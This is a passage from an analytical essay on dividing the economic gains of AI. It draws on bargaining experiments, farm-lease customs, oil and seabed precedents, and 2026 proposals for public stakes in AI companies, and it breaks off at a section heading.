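A commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that the builders of a superintelligent system could design it to favor themselves over the other shareholders, regardless of how many shares each held. Bostrom replies that officials in a government project could do the same, and that under open investment both the company and its host government would have to approve a dangerous step. This is a reasonable comparison between institutions, but real control could still differ from formal share ownership, and the voting classes could widen that difference. For example, someone with 1 per cent of the shares, each carrying 1,000 votes, would outvote the holders of the other 99 per cent by about ten to one if those shares carried one vote each.

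Bostrom concedes that rival states would probably keep developing their own AI even if they held many shares, because an export ban could leave them with dividends but without the technology. He hopes only that ownership would make them race a little less hard.

The division of gains could still matter even if they were large enough for one moderately generous owner to make everybody rich. Bostrom notes that people may care about their rank, and that a distant prospect of generosity won't calm a government that fears being left behind now. A shareholding is more "legible" than such a prospect, meaning that its owner can see exactly what it is. Everyone else can see it too, which also helps it serve as a focal point.

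### Which shares?

A company keeps a record of how many shares each investor holds. Countries have no such record, and different plausible measures give them different shares.

GDP is the most familiar measure, but it has two versions. At market exchange rates, the United States produces about 26 per cent of world output, according to the International Monetary Fund figures that Bostrom cites. Adjusted for purchasing power, or what money buys in each country, its share is about 15 per cent. If AI gains of $10 trillion in a year were divided in proportion to GDP, the United States would receive $2.6 trillion at market exchange rates or $1.5 trillion after the adjustment. Americans would get about $7,400 or $4,300 per person, and everyone else would average about $930 or $1,070.

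The two versions also put different countries first. The American economy is larger than China's at market exchange rates, while China's is larger after the adjustment. Each government could therefore claim the larger share and say in good faith that it was only asking for its existing share of world output.

Dividing gains by household wealth would favor countries whose residents own expensive homes and large investment portfolios, generally older and richer countries. The choice of measure would also affect the division within countries. By Bostrom's figures, the richest 1 per cent of Americans hold about 35 per cent of American wealth but 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares. They would receive about $350 billion of a $1 trillion gain to Americans if it were divided by wealth, and $540 billion if it were divided by shareholdings.

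Computing capacity is closer to what produces AI gains, and dividing gains by it would favor the United States. But American export limits affect how many advanced chips China can buy, so China would presumably reject a division that rewards the United States for imposing them. The parties would also have to decide whether a data center counts for the country where it stands, the country whose company owns it or the country whose customers use it.

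Equity in the leading AI companies has the strongest legal backing, but investors have not had equal access to it. In mid-2025 anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still private and chose their investors. Legal ownership also differs from control. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes in the largest American listed companies, mostly on behalf of people whose money they manage.

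In Roth's experiments, people who agreed on equality sometimes still disagreed about whether to equalize lottery tickets or money. This problem is worse for existing shares, because they can be measured in more units and each government knows roughly how well it would do under each one.

### Shares on what date?

The date on which shares are measured hardly matters in a slow-moving economy. Suppose A and B start with equal holdings. If A's grow by 5 per cent a year and B's by 2 per cent, their shares after three years are 52 and 48 per cent. If A's holdings instead double every year while B's grow by half, the shares after three years are 70 and 30 per cent. In that case, moving the date by three years changes the shares as much as switching to a different measure often would.

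AI companies have grown faster than that. According to Dai, Anthropic's initial round valued it at $1 billion. By August 2025, it was planning a round at $170 billion. Some of the increase came from new investment, and competitors also became more valuable. Even so, a division based on the earlier valuation would give Anthropic's owners a tiny fraction of what they would get under the later one.

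Each party will want the date when its own share is highest. A country that expects its lead to grow will want to wait, while one that expects to fall further behind will want shares counted immediately. They may sincerely disagree about which of them will pull ahead, since each has its own forecast of how AI will develop.

Measuring shares on a future date, such as a scheduled treaty review, would give the parties a reason to race to increase their holdings before then. A past date avoids this, because nobody can add to what they held last year. The powers at the Washington Naval Conference nearly did this by counting their fleets as they stood when the conference began, but they still argued about one battleship. An AI agreement would have to settle how to count half-built data centers, undelivered chips and models still in training, and whoever had gained most since the chosen date would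 call the count obsolete.

The parties could avoid choosing a date by updating the shares continually. But each would then get whatever it managed to build or buy, so the rule would no longer restrain anyone from racing for more.

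## Round numbers and precedents

Parties that cannot agree on a principle may still agree on a range. Two governments might both accept that the public should get between 16 and 24 per cent of AI profits, but have no argument for one figure in that range over another. They still have to settle on the same figure, and they can do so by choosing a round number or following the terms of an earlier settlement.

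### Why round numbers are easier to expect

The range from 16 to 24 contains nine whole numbers, so two parties who each picked one at random would match one time in nine. The only multiple of ten in the range is 20, so a party looking for a round number will find it and can expect the other to find it too.

Rounding can also remove differences between the parties' calculations. If one government's economists arrive at 18.3 per cent and another's at 21.6, neither can predict the other's figure without knowing its data and methods, but both can round to 20. This doesn't always work, since estimates of 24 and 26 per cent are closer together but become 20 and 30 when rounded to the nearest ten.

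House buyers and sellers seem to use round numbers in this way even when a lot of money is at stake. Pope, Pope and Sydnor (2015), in *Focal points and bargaining in housing markets*, found that negotiated prices in a large sample of American home sales bunch sharply at round numbers, especially multiples of $50,000. They argue that neither convenience nor asking prices easily explain the pattern. *Do Rounding-Off Heuristics Matter* (2023), which uses confidential data on individual offers, supports their point about asking prices. Sellers tend to list homes just below a round number, such as at $349,999, while buyers' offers and final prices cluster at round numbers.

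A government that opened by asking for a round share of AI gains might look ready to accept less, if online bargaining is a guide. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2015), in *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation*, studied millions of online bargaining exchanges and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 5 to 8 per cent lower than items listed at nearby precise prices. The offers also came 6 to 11 days sooner, and the items were slightly more likely to sell. Backus and his coauthors think that impatient sellers use round prices to show that they will accept less.

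Two sides can also pick different round numbers. In the 1992 card experiment, where players pooled their aces to earn £10, 24 per cent of those who held three of the four aces asked for £6. Isoni and colleagues describe this as the closest round number between an equal split and the £7.50 that players with three aces would get if the money were divided in proportion to aces. A demand for £6 is compatible only with a demand for £4 or less, but about half of the players with one ace asked for £5.

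### Farm leases in Illinois

The best evidence that simple fractions can override economic differences comes from farming. In a 1995 survey by the agricultural extension service in Illinois, 935 tenant farmers reported dividing the crop with the landowner. A lease could set any percentage, and a different one for each crop. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, found that almost all the leases applied one share to every crop and that three fractions covered about 99 per cent of them. In the 919 leases for which they tabulate both corn and fertilizer shares, the tenant got half the corn in 757, two thirds in 89, three fifths in 62 and some other share in 11.

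| Tenant's share | Northern Illinois (781 farms) | Southern Illinois (142 farms) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 94.8% | 14.0% |
| Three fifths | 2.3% | 31.0% |
| Two thirds | 1.7% | 53.5% |
| Any other | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Land quality matters to some extent. Southern soil is poorer on average, so a tenant there needs a larger share to earn a similar living. But soil also varies within each region, and the best farms in a county are often nearly twice as productive as the worst. Nearly every northern lease still gives the tenant half, on good land and bad. If owners and tenants were rounding off the share the market would set, shares should vary with the soil from farm to farm. Southern tenants also mostly get more than northern tenants on equally good soil, even though wages are lower in the south.

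Under an equal split of the crop, a tenant receives $30 an acre on land that yields $60 and $55 on land that yields $110, for much the same work. Burke and Young (2000), in *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts*, found that tenants' net returns rise sharply with soil quality, whereas standard theory predicts that the landowner would keep the extra return from better land.

Another explanation, from the economists Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck, is that uniform shares are a sensible way to stop either side from skimping or overspending on inputs. A tenant who pays half the fertilizer bill and gets half the crop has good reason to buy the right amount, and 717 of the 757 half-share leases did split fertilizer equally. This may explain why the shares of crop and cost match, but it is less clear why both are so often 50 per cent and almost never 55.

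Young and Burke think simple fractions spare the two sides a long argument that could damage their relationship. Governments dividing AI gains would have the same motive, but moving from one simple fraction to another would shift much more money. Going from a half to two thirds of $10 trillion shifts about $1.7 trillion.

### Ten per cent of what?

Whether a number is round depends on the unit. Suppose an AI company has $100 billion in yearly revenue, makes a profit of $20 billion and is worth $1 trillion. A government that takes 10 per cent of profits gets $2 billion a year. If it takes 10 per cent of revenue, it gets $10 billion, which is half the profit. If it takes 10 per cent of the shares, it gets an asset worth $100 billion, but its income depends on how much the company chooses to pay out. A company that is losing money owes nothing under a tax on profits but could owe a great deal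 under a tax on revenue.

Totals and individual payments have the same problem. Paying each of the world's 8.3 billion people $100 would cost $830 billion, while a $1 trillion fund would pay each of them about $120. Both plans contain a round number, but they differ by $170 billion. Sums of money also lose their roundness when converted from dollars to yuan, while percentages don't. The choice between fractions and percentages matters too, because a third is a simple fraction but 33.3 per cent is not a round percentage.

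Round numbers can help parties settle on a share if they have already agreed what to measure. Until then, each party can propose 10 per cent of whichever quantity favours it most.

### How a past settlement sustains itself

Roundness explains why Illinois leases use so few fractions, but not why neighbors with very different soil use the same fraction. Young and Burke argue that owners also consider what others nearby are doing. In their model, an owner is more likely to offer a lease if it earns more, if its terms are simpler or if more neighbors use it.

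They illustrate the model with an imaginary state where soils yield $85, $70 or $60 an acre. Leases set the tenant's share of the crop in steps of 10 per cent, and no tenant will work for less than $32. Owners who ignored their neighbors would offer the lowest share a tenant would accept, which is 40 per cent on the best soil, 50 on the middle soil and 60 on the worst. The north has only the two better soils and the south only the two poorer ones. When neighbors influence each other strongly enough, nearly everyone in the north settles on a tenant's share of 50 per cent and nearly everyone in the south on 60.

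The two customs don't merge, however strong the pull to match neighbors becomes. The southern custom can't fall to 50 per cent, because tenants on the worst soil would leave. If the north moved up to 60, every northern owner would lose a tenth of the crop, while only the farms along the boundary would gain by matching their neighbors. The model's pattern looks much like the real one, but Young and Burke couldn't test the influence of neighbors directly, because the survey recorded each farm's location only by county.

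Roth and Schoumaker describe the same effect between two people in a thought experiment. A man bargains repeatedly over a sum of money with opponents who have secretly agreed to let him take 80 per cent. A newcomer then bargains with him once, and both know his record. The man expects 80 per cent, so the newcomer runs a serious risk by asking for more than 20 per cent, even though neither the rules nor the money favors that split.

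Their actual experiment had two stages. Both players first stated a demand, and if the demands were incompatible, each then either repeated the demand or accepted the other's offer. Suppose the player with the $40 prize demands 50 of the 100 lottery tickets and the player with the $10 prize demands 80:

1. The $40 player can accept 20 tickets for certain. Repeating the demand brings 50 if the other gives in and nothing if the other holds firm.
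2. Repeating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the other holds firm is below 60 per cent.
3. The $10 player chooses between a certain 50 tickets and a gamble on 80, so for this player the limit is 37.5 per cent.

In Harsanyi's theory, rational players base their expectations on the game itself, and the player with the lower limit gives in. Here the $10 player has the lower limit, so the result is 50–50. But a $40 player whose earlier opponents all held firm will expect the current opponent to do the same, and will accept the 20 tickets.

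That is roughly what happened. The table covers the last ten rounds, when all three groups of ten were bargaining with real people.

| Earlier experience | $40 player's average share of tickets when the pair agreed | Games without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Computer opponents that favored equal money (20–80) | 27.3% | 9 of 50 |
| Real opponents only | 43.2% | 15 of 50 |
| Computer opponents that favored equal tickets (50–50) | 49.7% | 9 of 50 |

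The differences lasted because players kept meeting others who expected the same division. A shared history may also have reduced the number of failed games, although the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The experiment is weaker evidence that arbitrary precedents last, because in both histories players learned to expect a division that was already attractive as a form of equality. No group learned to expect a 35–65 split of the tickets, so the experiment can't show whether a division with nothing else in its favor would have lasted as well.

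### Precedents that drift

Binmore and colleagues trained groups of players toward four outcomes, some with less to support them than others. The players learned to start near the outcome they were trained toward, though the largest total was the hardest to teach. After 40 games, groups trained toward equal gains were on average 2.6 lottery tickets away from that outcome, compared with 1.5 for the largest total and 0.1 for the largest product.

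Small incentives were enough to cause this. In the first real games, a typical player in the equal-gains groups could add about 0.6 of a ticket, worth six cents, by changing her demand. By the end, she could gain only about a tenth of a cent. A screen display showed most players which demand would earn them the most, but groups without that aid drifted just as far.

In the plain demand game, a precedent could in theory fix any division that uses up the whole total. Binmore and colleagues blurred the limit on total demands so that slightly excessive demands sometimes succeeded, which narrowed the range of stable outcomes. Their groups kept to the division they had been trained on only when it was in or very near that range. Similarly, Japan respected the 1922 naval ratios only while it preferred them to a naval arms race.

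The players could also move in tiny steps, a tenth of a ticket at a time. Binmore and colleagues chose a bargaining game partly because it allows such gradual change, whereas drivers in a country can't move gradually from the left side of the road to the right. Round numbers may protect a precedent by making small changes harder. An Illinois owner who wants more than half the crop has no customary share slightly above half to ask for, so he must demand a conspicuously different fraction or accept the current one. A 20 per cent levy on AI profits would probably be harder to erode than one of 18.3 per cent, since nobody would have much reason to defend 18.3 against 18.

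### Old borders

States have long used precedents to divide territory. In *The Making of the Territorial Order*, Carter and Goemans (2011) examined the new international borders that secession, partition and force produced in the twentieth century. They found that these borders generally follow earlier administrative frontiers, such as the line between two provinces, rather than lines that would separate nations or be easy to defend. Borders that follow earlier frontiers lead to fewer territorial disputes, and the disputes that do arise are less likely to turn violent.

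Carter and Goemans argue that an old boundary gives negotiators somewhere to stop, much as the river did for Schelling's commanders. They also argue that it helps people coordinate for years afterward, because officials, traders and residents already know where it runs and which authority governs each side.

Some of the difference may arise because governments on good terms are readier to accept an old line and would have had fewer disputes anyway. Statesmen also do not always defer to existing lines. After the First World War, military, economic and ethnic considerations also shaped the new boundaries of Europe and the Near East.

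Old borders can also cause conflict when there are several of them, because a state that wants more land can cite an earlier border that favored it. In *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes*, Abramson and Carter (2016) mapped European boundaries from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 to the start of the French Revolution. They found that competing historical borders drove the territorial claims that states made after the Congress of Vienna in 1815.

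### Precedents for AI gains

Roth and Schoumaker's players were repeating the same game, but nobody has divided AI gains before. The parties would have to borrow a precedent from something else. It can guide them only if it clearly resembles the new case, the parties all know about it and know that the others do, and no other precedent fits equally well.

Oil, radio spectrum, the deep seabed and nuclear technology all resemble AI in some ways. The table applies their terms to the company with $100 billion in revenue and $20 billion in profit.

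| Precedent | Who benefits | What the company would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, under the 50–50 agreements of the 1940s and 1950s | The government of the producing country | $10 billion a year |
| Oil, under Norway's 78 per cent tax on profits | The government of the producing country | $15.6 billion a year |
| Seabed, at the top rate of 7 per cent of production | Other countries, through an international authority | $7 billion a year |
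| Radio spectrum | The government that auctions the licenses | The winning bid, whatever the later profit |
| Nuclear technology | Countries that give up nuclear weapons | Nothing, but they gain access to civilian technology |

None of these comparisons is clear enough to settle how to divide the gains. An oil-producing state usually owns the oil before any company drills for it, whereas AI companies build their own models. An AI company could accept the comparison with spectrum more easily, since winning bidders keep whatever they earn beyond the license price, but spectrum is scarce in a way that software is not.

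The seabed rate comes from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires payments on minerals that a coastal state extracts from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore. The convention declares seabed minerals beyond any country's jurisdiction to be the common heritage of mankind. Poorer countries could make the same claim about the human writing that AI companies use to train their models. The United States, where many of those companies are based, has never ratified the convention.

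Nuclear technology is an apt comparison for those who fear that AI could be a weapon as well as a source of wealth. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, while five countries kept their arsenals for the time being. The governments leading in AI might like a similar bargain because it would let them share access to AI on their own terms without promising anyone a share of the money.

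Most governments know the outline of the nuclear bargain, but probably few officials outside maritime law could name the 7 per cent rate. Roth and Schoumaker showed players each other's records on a screen before every game in the last ten rounds of their experiment. A government could similarly publicize an obscure precedent, but its rivals could publicize their own.

The 50–50 oil agreements show how widely a well-known precedent can spread. Venezuela established the principle in the 1940s, Saudi Arabia obtained the same terms from its American oil company in 1950, and other Middle Eastern producers soon followed. Half was a round number, and each government could see what the others had won. The split also cost the American companies less than it appeared, because they could deduct the payments from their US taxes. In the 1970s the producing countries used their greater power to take much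 more than half.

AI gains fall furthest short of the last condition, that no rival precedent be equally close. A host government will prefer the precedent of oil, a company will prefer spectrum, and a country with no AI industry will prefer the seabed. The oil funds of Alaska and Norway and the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel are further candidates. Like the states that Abramson and Carter studied, each party can find a respectable precedent for what it already wants.

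The first major settlement over AI gains would resemble later ones much more closely than anything in the table does, and everyone interested in the subject would hear of it. A government that expects to bargain repeatedly therefore has reason to care about its first deal even if little money is at stake. But the settlement may not spread everywhere. If one group of countries settled on taking a fifth of AI profits and another on half, Young and Burke's model suggests that both customs could last, with most of the friction where the two groups tax the same companies.

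## Shares proposed for public ownership of AI companies

In 2026 American politicians and AI companies began to propose specific shares of those companies for public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed half. According to press reports, OpenAI offered between 1 and 5 per cent of itself. President Trump repeatedly referred to the 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel that his administration had taken the year before. Half resembles an equal split, a very small stake leaves existing ownership almost unchanged, and the Intel figure is a precedent. The dispute therefore provides early evidence on whether any of these rules brings real parties closer to agreement.

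### Half of the shares

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would require a company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI to issue new shares until the Treasury held 50 per cent of its equity. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, so someone who had owned a tenth of the company would own a twentieth. The bill covers AI chips, data centers and advanced robotics as well as large AI models.

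Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the bill also applies to shares issued later, including those a company gives its staff. For each new share, the company would also owe the government one, which would keep the public's stake at half.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (2026), Sanders argues that companies built AI from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share in the wealth. This argument supports some public share, but not half in particular, since it could equally support 80 per cent. Much of the material also came from people outside the United States, who would receive nothing from his proposed fund.

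Control is a better reason for choosing half. Sanders wants the government to have enough votes and board seats to block decisions that hurt citizens. With 49 per cent of the votes, the government would lose whenever the other shareholders united against it, while with 51 per cent it could outvote them all. At exactly 50 per cent, neither side can win without some support from the other, so half stands out as a voting share for reasons unrelated to fairness. This is a reason to give the government half the votes but not necessarily half the profits, since companies can issue shares with different voting rights.

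### Five per cent or less

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in its April 2026 policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Fortune (2026) quotes the paper's statement that the fund "could be distributed directly to citizens", whatever their starting wealth. The Financial Times later reported specific percentages. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* (2026), OpenAI would donate between 1 and 5 per cent of its equity, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a government stake with White House officials for more than a year. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, describes a wider version in which every leading AI company would give 5 per cent.

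A donation would cost taxpayers nothing up front and give the public part of any future growth. Neither advantage explains why the stake should be 5 per cent instead of 3 or 8. Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) suggests that the offer could improve relations with the administration and prevent public anger, in which case the right amount is whatever would achieve both.

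A 5 per cent public stake would appeal to the present owners because it takes only a small, round number off their existing ownership and leaves them with 95 per cent. Investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion in June, so the reported range of 1 to 5 per cent would be worth about $8.5 billion to $42.5 billion. Unless the terms protected the government's stake, it would shrink as the company issued more shares. If OpenAI increased its number of shares by a quarter, a 5 per cent stake would fall to 4 per cent.

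It isn't clear that OpenAI ever made a firm offer. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). A week later, Altman complained that the reports contained many inaccuracies, according to Fortune (2026). In October, Cameron's blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) relayed a Washington Sun report that Altman had privately denied the plan.

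The 5 per cent figure is a much weaker focal point than the lone proposal in Schelling's letter puzzle, because its supposed proposer disputes the reports and a much larger figure is already public.

### Ten per cent of Intel

The government got its Intel stake by bargaining over federal grants it had promised but not yet paid. In August 2025, the administration converted the grants into a 9.9 per cent stake, then worth about $10 billion. In *An hour in the Oval Office with the CEO-in-Chief, President Trump*, Trump told Shontell (2026) that he had asked Intel's chief executive for 10 per cent "for free". The executive agreed at once, and Trump concluded that he should have asked for more.

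*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, justified the deal by citing national security and a better return for taxpayers. These reasons again support taking a stake, but not a tenth in particular.

Trump has used the Intel deal to answer questions about AI companies. On June 5, he recalled telling Intel that "you have to give us 10% of the company" (CEOInterviews, *Donald Trump on government equity stakes*). In July, CNBC (2026) asked him whether OpenAI might give up 5% and whether he would like other AI companies to do the same. He told the Intel story again and estimated the government's gain at about $70 billion.

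But Trump did not say that AI companies should give 10 per cent. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supported giving Americans a stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* (2026). When asked about it again for an October interview in TIME, which Cameron quotes, Trump answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

Intel is also an imperfect model for an AI company. It was struggling, and the government could withhold its grants, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have raised enormous sums from private investors. The government has other leverage over them, such as its influence over the release of new models. Fortune reports that officials lifted restrictions on access to Anthropic's models in late June, after weeks of talks in which the company added cybersecurity safeguards.

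The administration has not treated 10 per cent as a fixed rule either. The Pentagon agreed to take about 15 per cent of MP Materials, a rare earths producer, a month before the Intel deal. Later in 2025, the government took 10 per cent of Trilogy Metals and 5 per cent of Lithium Americas. These figures are all multiples of five, as would be expected if people are drawn to round numbers.

The government's cut of chip sales to China changed even faster. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips in return for export licenses. Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20 per cent and the company's chief executive had bargained him down. In December he announced a 25 per cent cut for a more powerful Nvidia chip. If 15 per cent had become a focal point, he should have found it harder to ask for 25 per cent four months later.

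### Shares that vary

Some proposals do not set a single percentage. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, suggested that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The promise would cost a company little unless it became far richer than any company today, so companies might agree to it before they knew which of them would earn such profits.

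One illustrative schedule exempts profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output. The company then gives 1 per cent of its profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of any above that. The table applies this schedule to a world output of $100 trillion a year.

| Company's yearly profit | Amount given | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
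| $20 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $1 trillion | $9 billion | 0.9% |
| $5 trillion | $809 billion | 16% |
| $20 trillion | $6.8 trillion | 34% |

A schedule of rising rates can also include a 50% share, but here it applies only to the top portion of an extremely large profit. Rising rates fit the common view that those who gain the most should give the most. However, they require the parties to agree on several rates and thresholds, and no particular set is the obvious choice.

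Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out his own proposals in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Semafor describes his plan for sharing the gains as a universal basic income funded by taxes on AI companies. Under such a plan, the amount the public received would depend on a tax rate, and owners would keep all of their equity. Anthropic has also suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI, in a passage that Sanders quotes in support of the bill. But according to Free Press Journal, the company was not discussing donating equity with the administration.

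In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would collect part of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help to create private value. One example is faster access to the electricity grid, which data centers badly need. The proposal follows the logic of the Intel deal, in which the government took a stake in return for what it gave. A company that received more help would presumably owe more, so the share would differ from project to project and there would be no single percentage for everybody to expect.

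### What Alaska and Norway are precedents for

Sanders cites the oil funds of Alaska and Norway to show that the idea is not new. Norway's fund holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Both funds show that a government can invest a windfall for its people, but neither is a precedent for taking half of a company.

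Alaska's constitution requires the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties and similar income in a fund. Norway's fund receives the government's net income from petroleum, much of which comes from the 78 per cent tax on oil profits. Both funds invest in many industries, while Sanders's fund would at first hold shares only in AI companies.

Alaska may have influenced the smaller numbers in the plan. The bill would allow yearly spending of 5 per cent of the fund's average value, the rate Alaska now uses. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders promises a first payment of more than $1,000 to everyone in America, and Alaska's 2025 dividend was $1,000.

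That payment follows from the office's estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5 per cent of this would distribute $350 billion, or about $1,000 to each of 349 million people. If the government instead took a 5 per cent stake in the same companies and paid out at the same rate, each person would get about $100. A voter who remembers the payment but not the size of the stake would see $1,000 as the natural figure and a 5 per cent stake as far too little.

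### Half of what?

The next table applies the main American figures to the company from the last section, which has $100 billion in revenue, $20 billion in profit and a value of $1 trillion. It treats the cut of chip sales as a cut of all the company's revenue.

| Figure | Share of what | Value for this company | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Sanders's bill) | Equity | $500 billion in shares | Equal division |
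| 1–5% (OpenAI's reported offer) | Equity | $10–50 billion in shares | Existing shares |
| 9.9% (Intel) | Equity | $99 billion in shares | Precedent |
| 15%, later 25% (chip sales to China) | Revenue | $15–25 billion a year | Round numbers |

A 25 per cent share of the company's revenue would exceed its entire profit, although 25 per cent is only half the percentage Sanders proposes.

A 50 per cent stake would give the public a claim on more than half of a company's profit, because the US government already taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent. If the company paid the full rate, it would have 79 per cent of its profit left, and the public's shares would entitle it to half of that. Together, the tax and the shares would give the public a claim on 60.5 per cent of the profit. With a 5 per cent stake, the total would be about 25 per cent.

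The government would need a stake of about 37 per cent for the public and the other shareholders to have equal claims on the profit. That stake would divide the profit more equally than a 50 per cent stake, but the number 37 has no obvious appeal. Roth's players had a similar choice between equal lottery tickets and equal money. In this dispute, people have chosen to equalize the number of shares.

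Cameron objects that technology companies pay very small dividends because they reinvest their profits, so the fund could not pay out 5 per cent a year without selling shares and losing votes. In the example company, the fund would hold $500 billion of shares and would need $25 billion a year in dividends. The shareholders who own the other half would be due the same amount, so the company would have to pay out $50 billion, two and a half times its profit. Congress could spend less than 5 per cent, but that would reduce the $1,000 payment.

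### Has any figure become focal?

A focal figure should draw rival proposals toward it, but no figure has done so. Sanders proposed half in the essay and kept that figure in the bill. He and Altman met in Washington to discuss a wealth fund, according to Free Press Journal, but the highest figure in the reports about OpenAI remained 5 per cent. Trump's regret about Intel suggests that he would now ask for more than 10 per cent, though it is unclear how much more.

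If a figure were focal, independent proposals would also tend to repeat it. Half recurs in the top bracket of the Windfall Clause and in the oil agreements of the 1940s and 1950s, but there it is half of profits rather than of ownership. Only Altman's own reported plan extends the 5 per cent figure from OpenAI to the rest of the industry. Most of the repetition of 10 per cent has come from Trump, whose officials have also settled for 5 and 15 per cent.

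People might also defend a focal figure as obvious. Sanders comes closest when he writes that "the principle is simple", but he means the principle that the public should share in the wealth, and he doesn't defend the number in the same way. The lack of argument for a figure isn't by itself evidence that it isn't focal, since nobody in Schelling's survey had to justify choosing Grand Central Station. But those respondents expected strangers to go there, while neither side in this dispute seems to expect the other to accept its figure.

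Some participants dispute that shares are the right thing to divide. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that there are better ways to reach Sanders's goals, because public ownership would tie the public interest to corporate profits. Cameron asks why a government that wants to regulate AI companies would buy into them first.

The consequences of disagreement probably matter more than any of these numbers. Unlike players in the demand game, the companies' owners keep everything they have if nobody agrees, so they have little reason to accept a figure they dislike just because it is conspicuous. Public anger or the threat of regulation could give them a reason. OpenAI and Anthropic's planned stock market listings might serve as a loose deadline, since a later transfer would also take shares from small investors and pension funds.

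### The survey behind the 69 per cent

Supporters of the bill can point to a poll in which 69 per cent of Americans backed a 50 per cent transfer. The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19 and published the questions in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes CNBC's report on the poll.

Verasight randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of a question. It told 849 people that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Of these, 69 per cent supported the proposal, 21 per cent strongly and 48 per cent somewhat. The other 841 people saw a version that named Sanders, and 64 per cent were in favor. According to Webull, Sanders wrote that 69 per cent supported "my bill", which matches the result from the version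 that didn't name him.

The difference between the two versions could be due to chance. Verasight gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for the whole sample, which implies about 4 points for each half and more than 5 for the gap between them. Sanders's name seems to have mattered more to Republicans. *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of Republicans supported the proposal when it was attributed to an unnamed senator and 48 per cent when it was attributed to Sanders.

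The questions listed no "don't know" option, so people who had never thought about the matter had to pick a side. More importantly, 50 per cent was the only share that Verasight offered. The result shows that many Americans will accept half when someone proposes it, but not that they would have chosen half themselves or that they prefer it to 40 or 60 per cent.

Other polls hint that people support the idea of a public share more than any specific number. The Washington Times (2025) reports that 71 per cent of 600 respondents approved of government stakes in companies after the Intel deal. In *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), Verasight found that 39.9 per cent selected a tax on AI companies to fund a dividend, more than any other policy on the list. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, but support for government stakes after the Intel deal, which covered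 a tenth of one company, was about as high as support for taking half of a whole industry.

A better survey would randomly vary the percentage each person is asked about. If half were special, support should fall noticeably more between 50 and 55 per cent than between 45 and 50. Even that survey would measure only what people find acceptable. To find a focal point, researchers could ask people to name the share they expect most others to name, and pay them for matching, as experimenters have done with lists of cities. They would have to ask AI executives and government officials the same question, because those groups would have no reason to settle on a figure that stands out only to the public.

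## When parties follow different rules

An agreement on AI gains can use only one figure for each share, so half and 5 per cent cannot both be the public's stake in an AI company. The ace-card experiment that Mehta, Starmer and Sugden ran in 1992 gives some idea of how often two reasonable rules collide. When one player held three of the four aces and the other held one, the pair could divide the £10 equally or in proportion to the aces. Isoni and colleagues list the most common demands. If players meet at random, multiplying the shares gives the chance of each combination:

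| | Three-ace player asks for £5 (52%) | Asks for £6 (24%) | Asks for £7.50 (12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-ace player asks for £5 (48%) | 25.0%: exact fit | 11.5%: clash | 5.8%: clash |
| One-ace player asks for £2.50 (33%) | 17.2%: £2.50 unclaimed | 7.9%: £1.50 unclaimed | 4.0%: exact fit |

The two demands add up to exactly £10 in 29 per cent of pairs. They clash in 17 per cent, leaving both players with nothing, and leave money unclaimed in 25 per cent. The other 29 per cent of pairs include at least one player whose demand Isoni and colleagues do not list, so the rate of clashes could be anywhere from 17 to 46 per cent. By contrast, when each player held two aces, both players would have asked for £5 in about 90 per cent of random pairs.

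Pairs who made only the listed demands would earn £6.81 on average. They would lose £2.42 to clashing demands and only 77p by claiming too little.

On the same figures, someone with three aces would have averaged at least £4.05 by asking for half and at most £3.90 by asking for the proportional £7.50. Someone with one ace would have done best by asking for £4, which neither rule gives but which is compatible with demands of both £5 and £6. A party that can't tell which rule the other side will follow may therefore do better by asking for an amount that neither rule gives.

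### Why each side believes in its own rule

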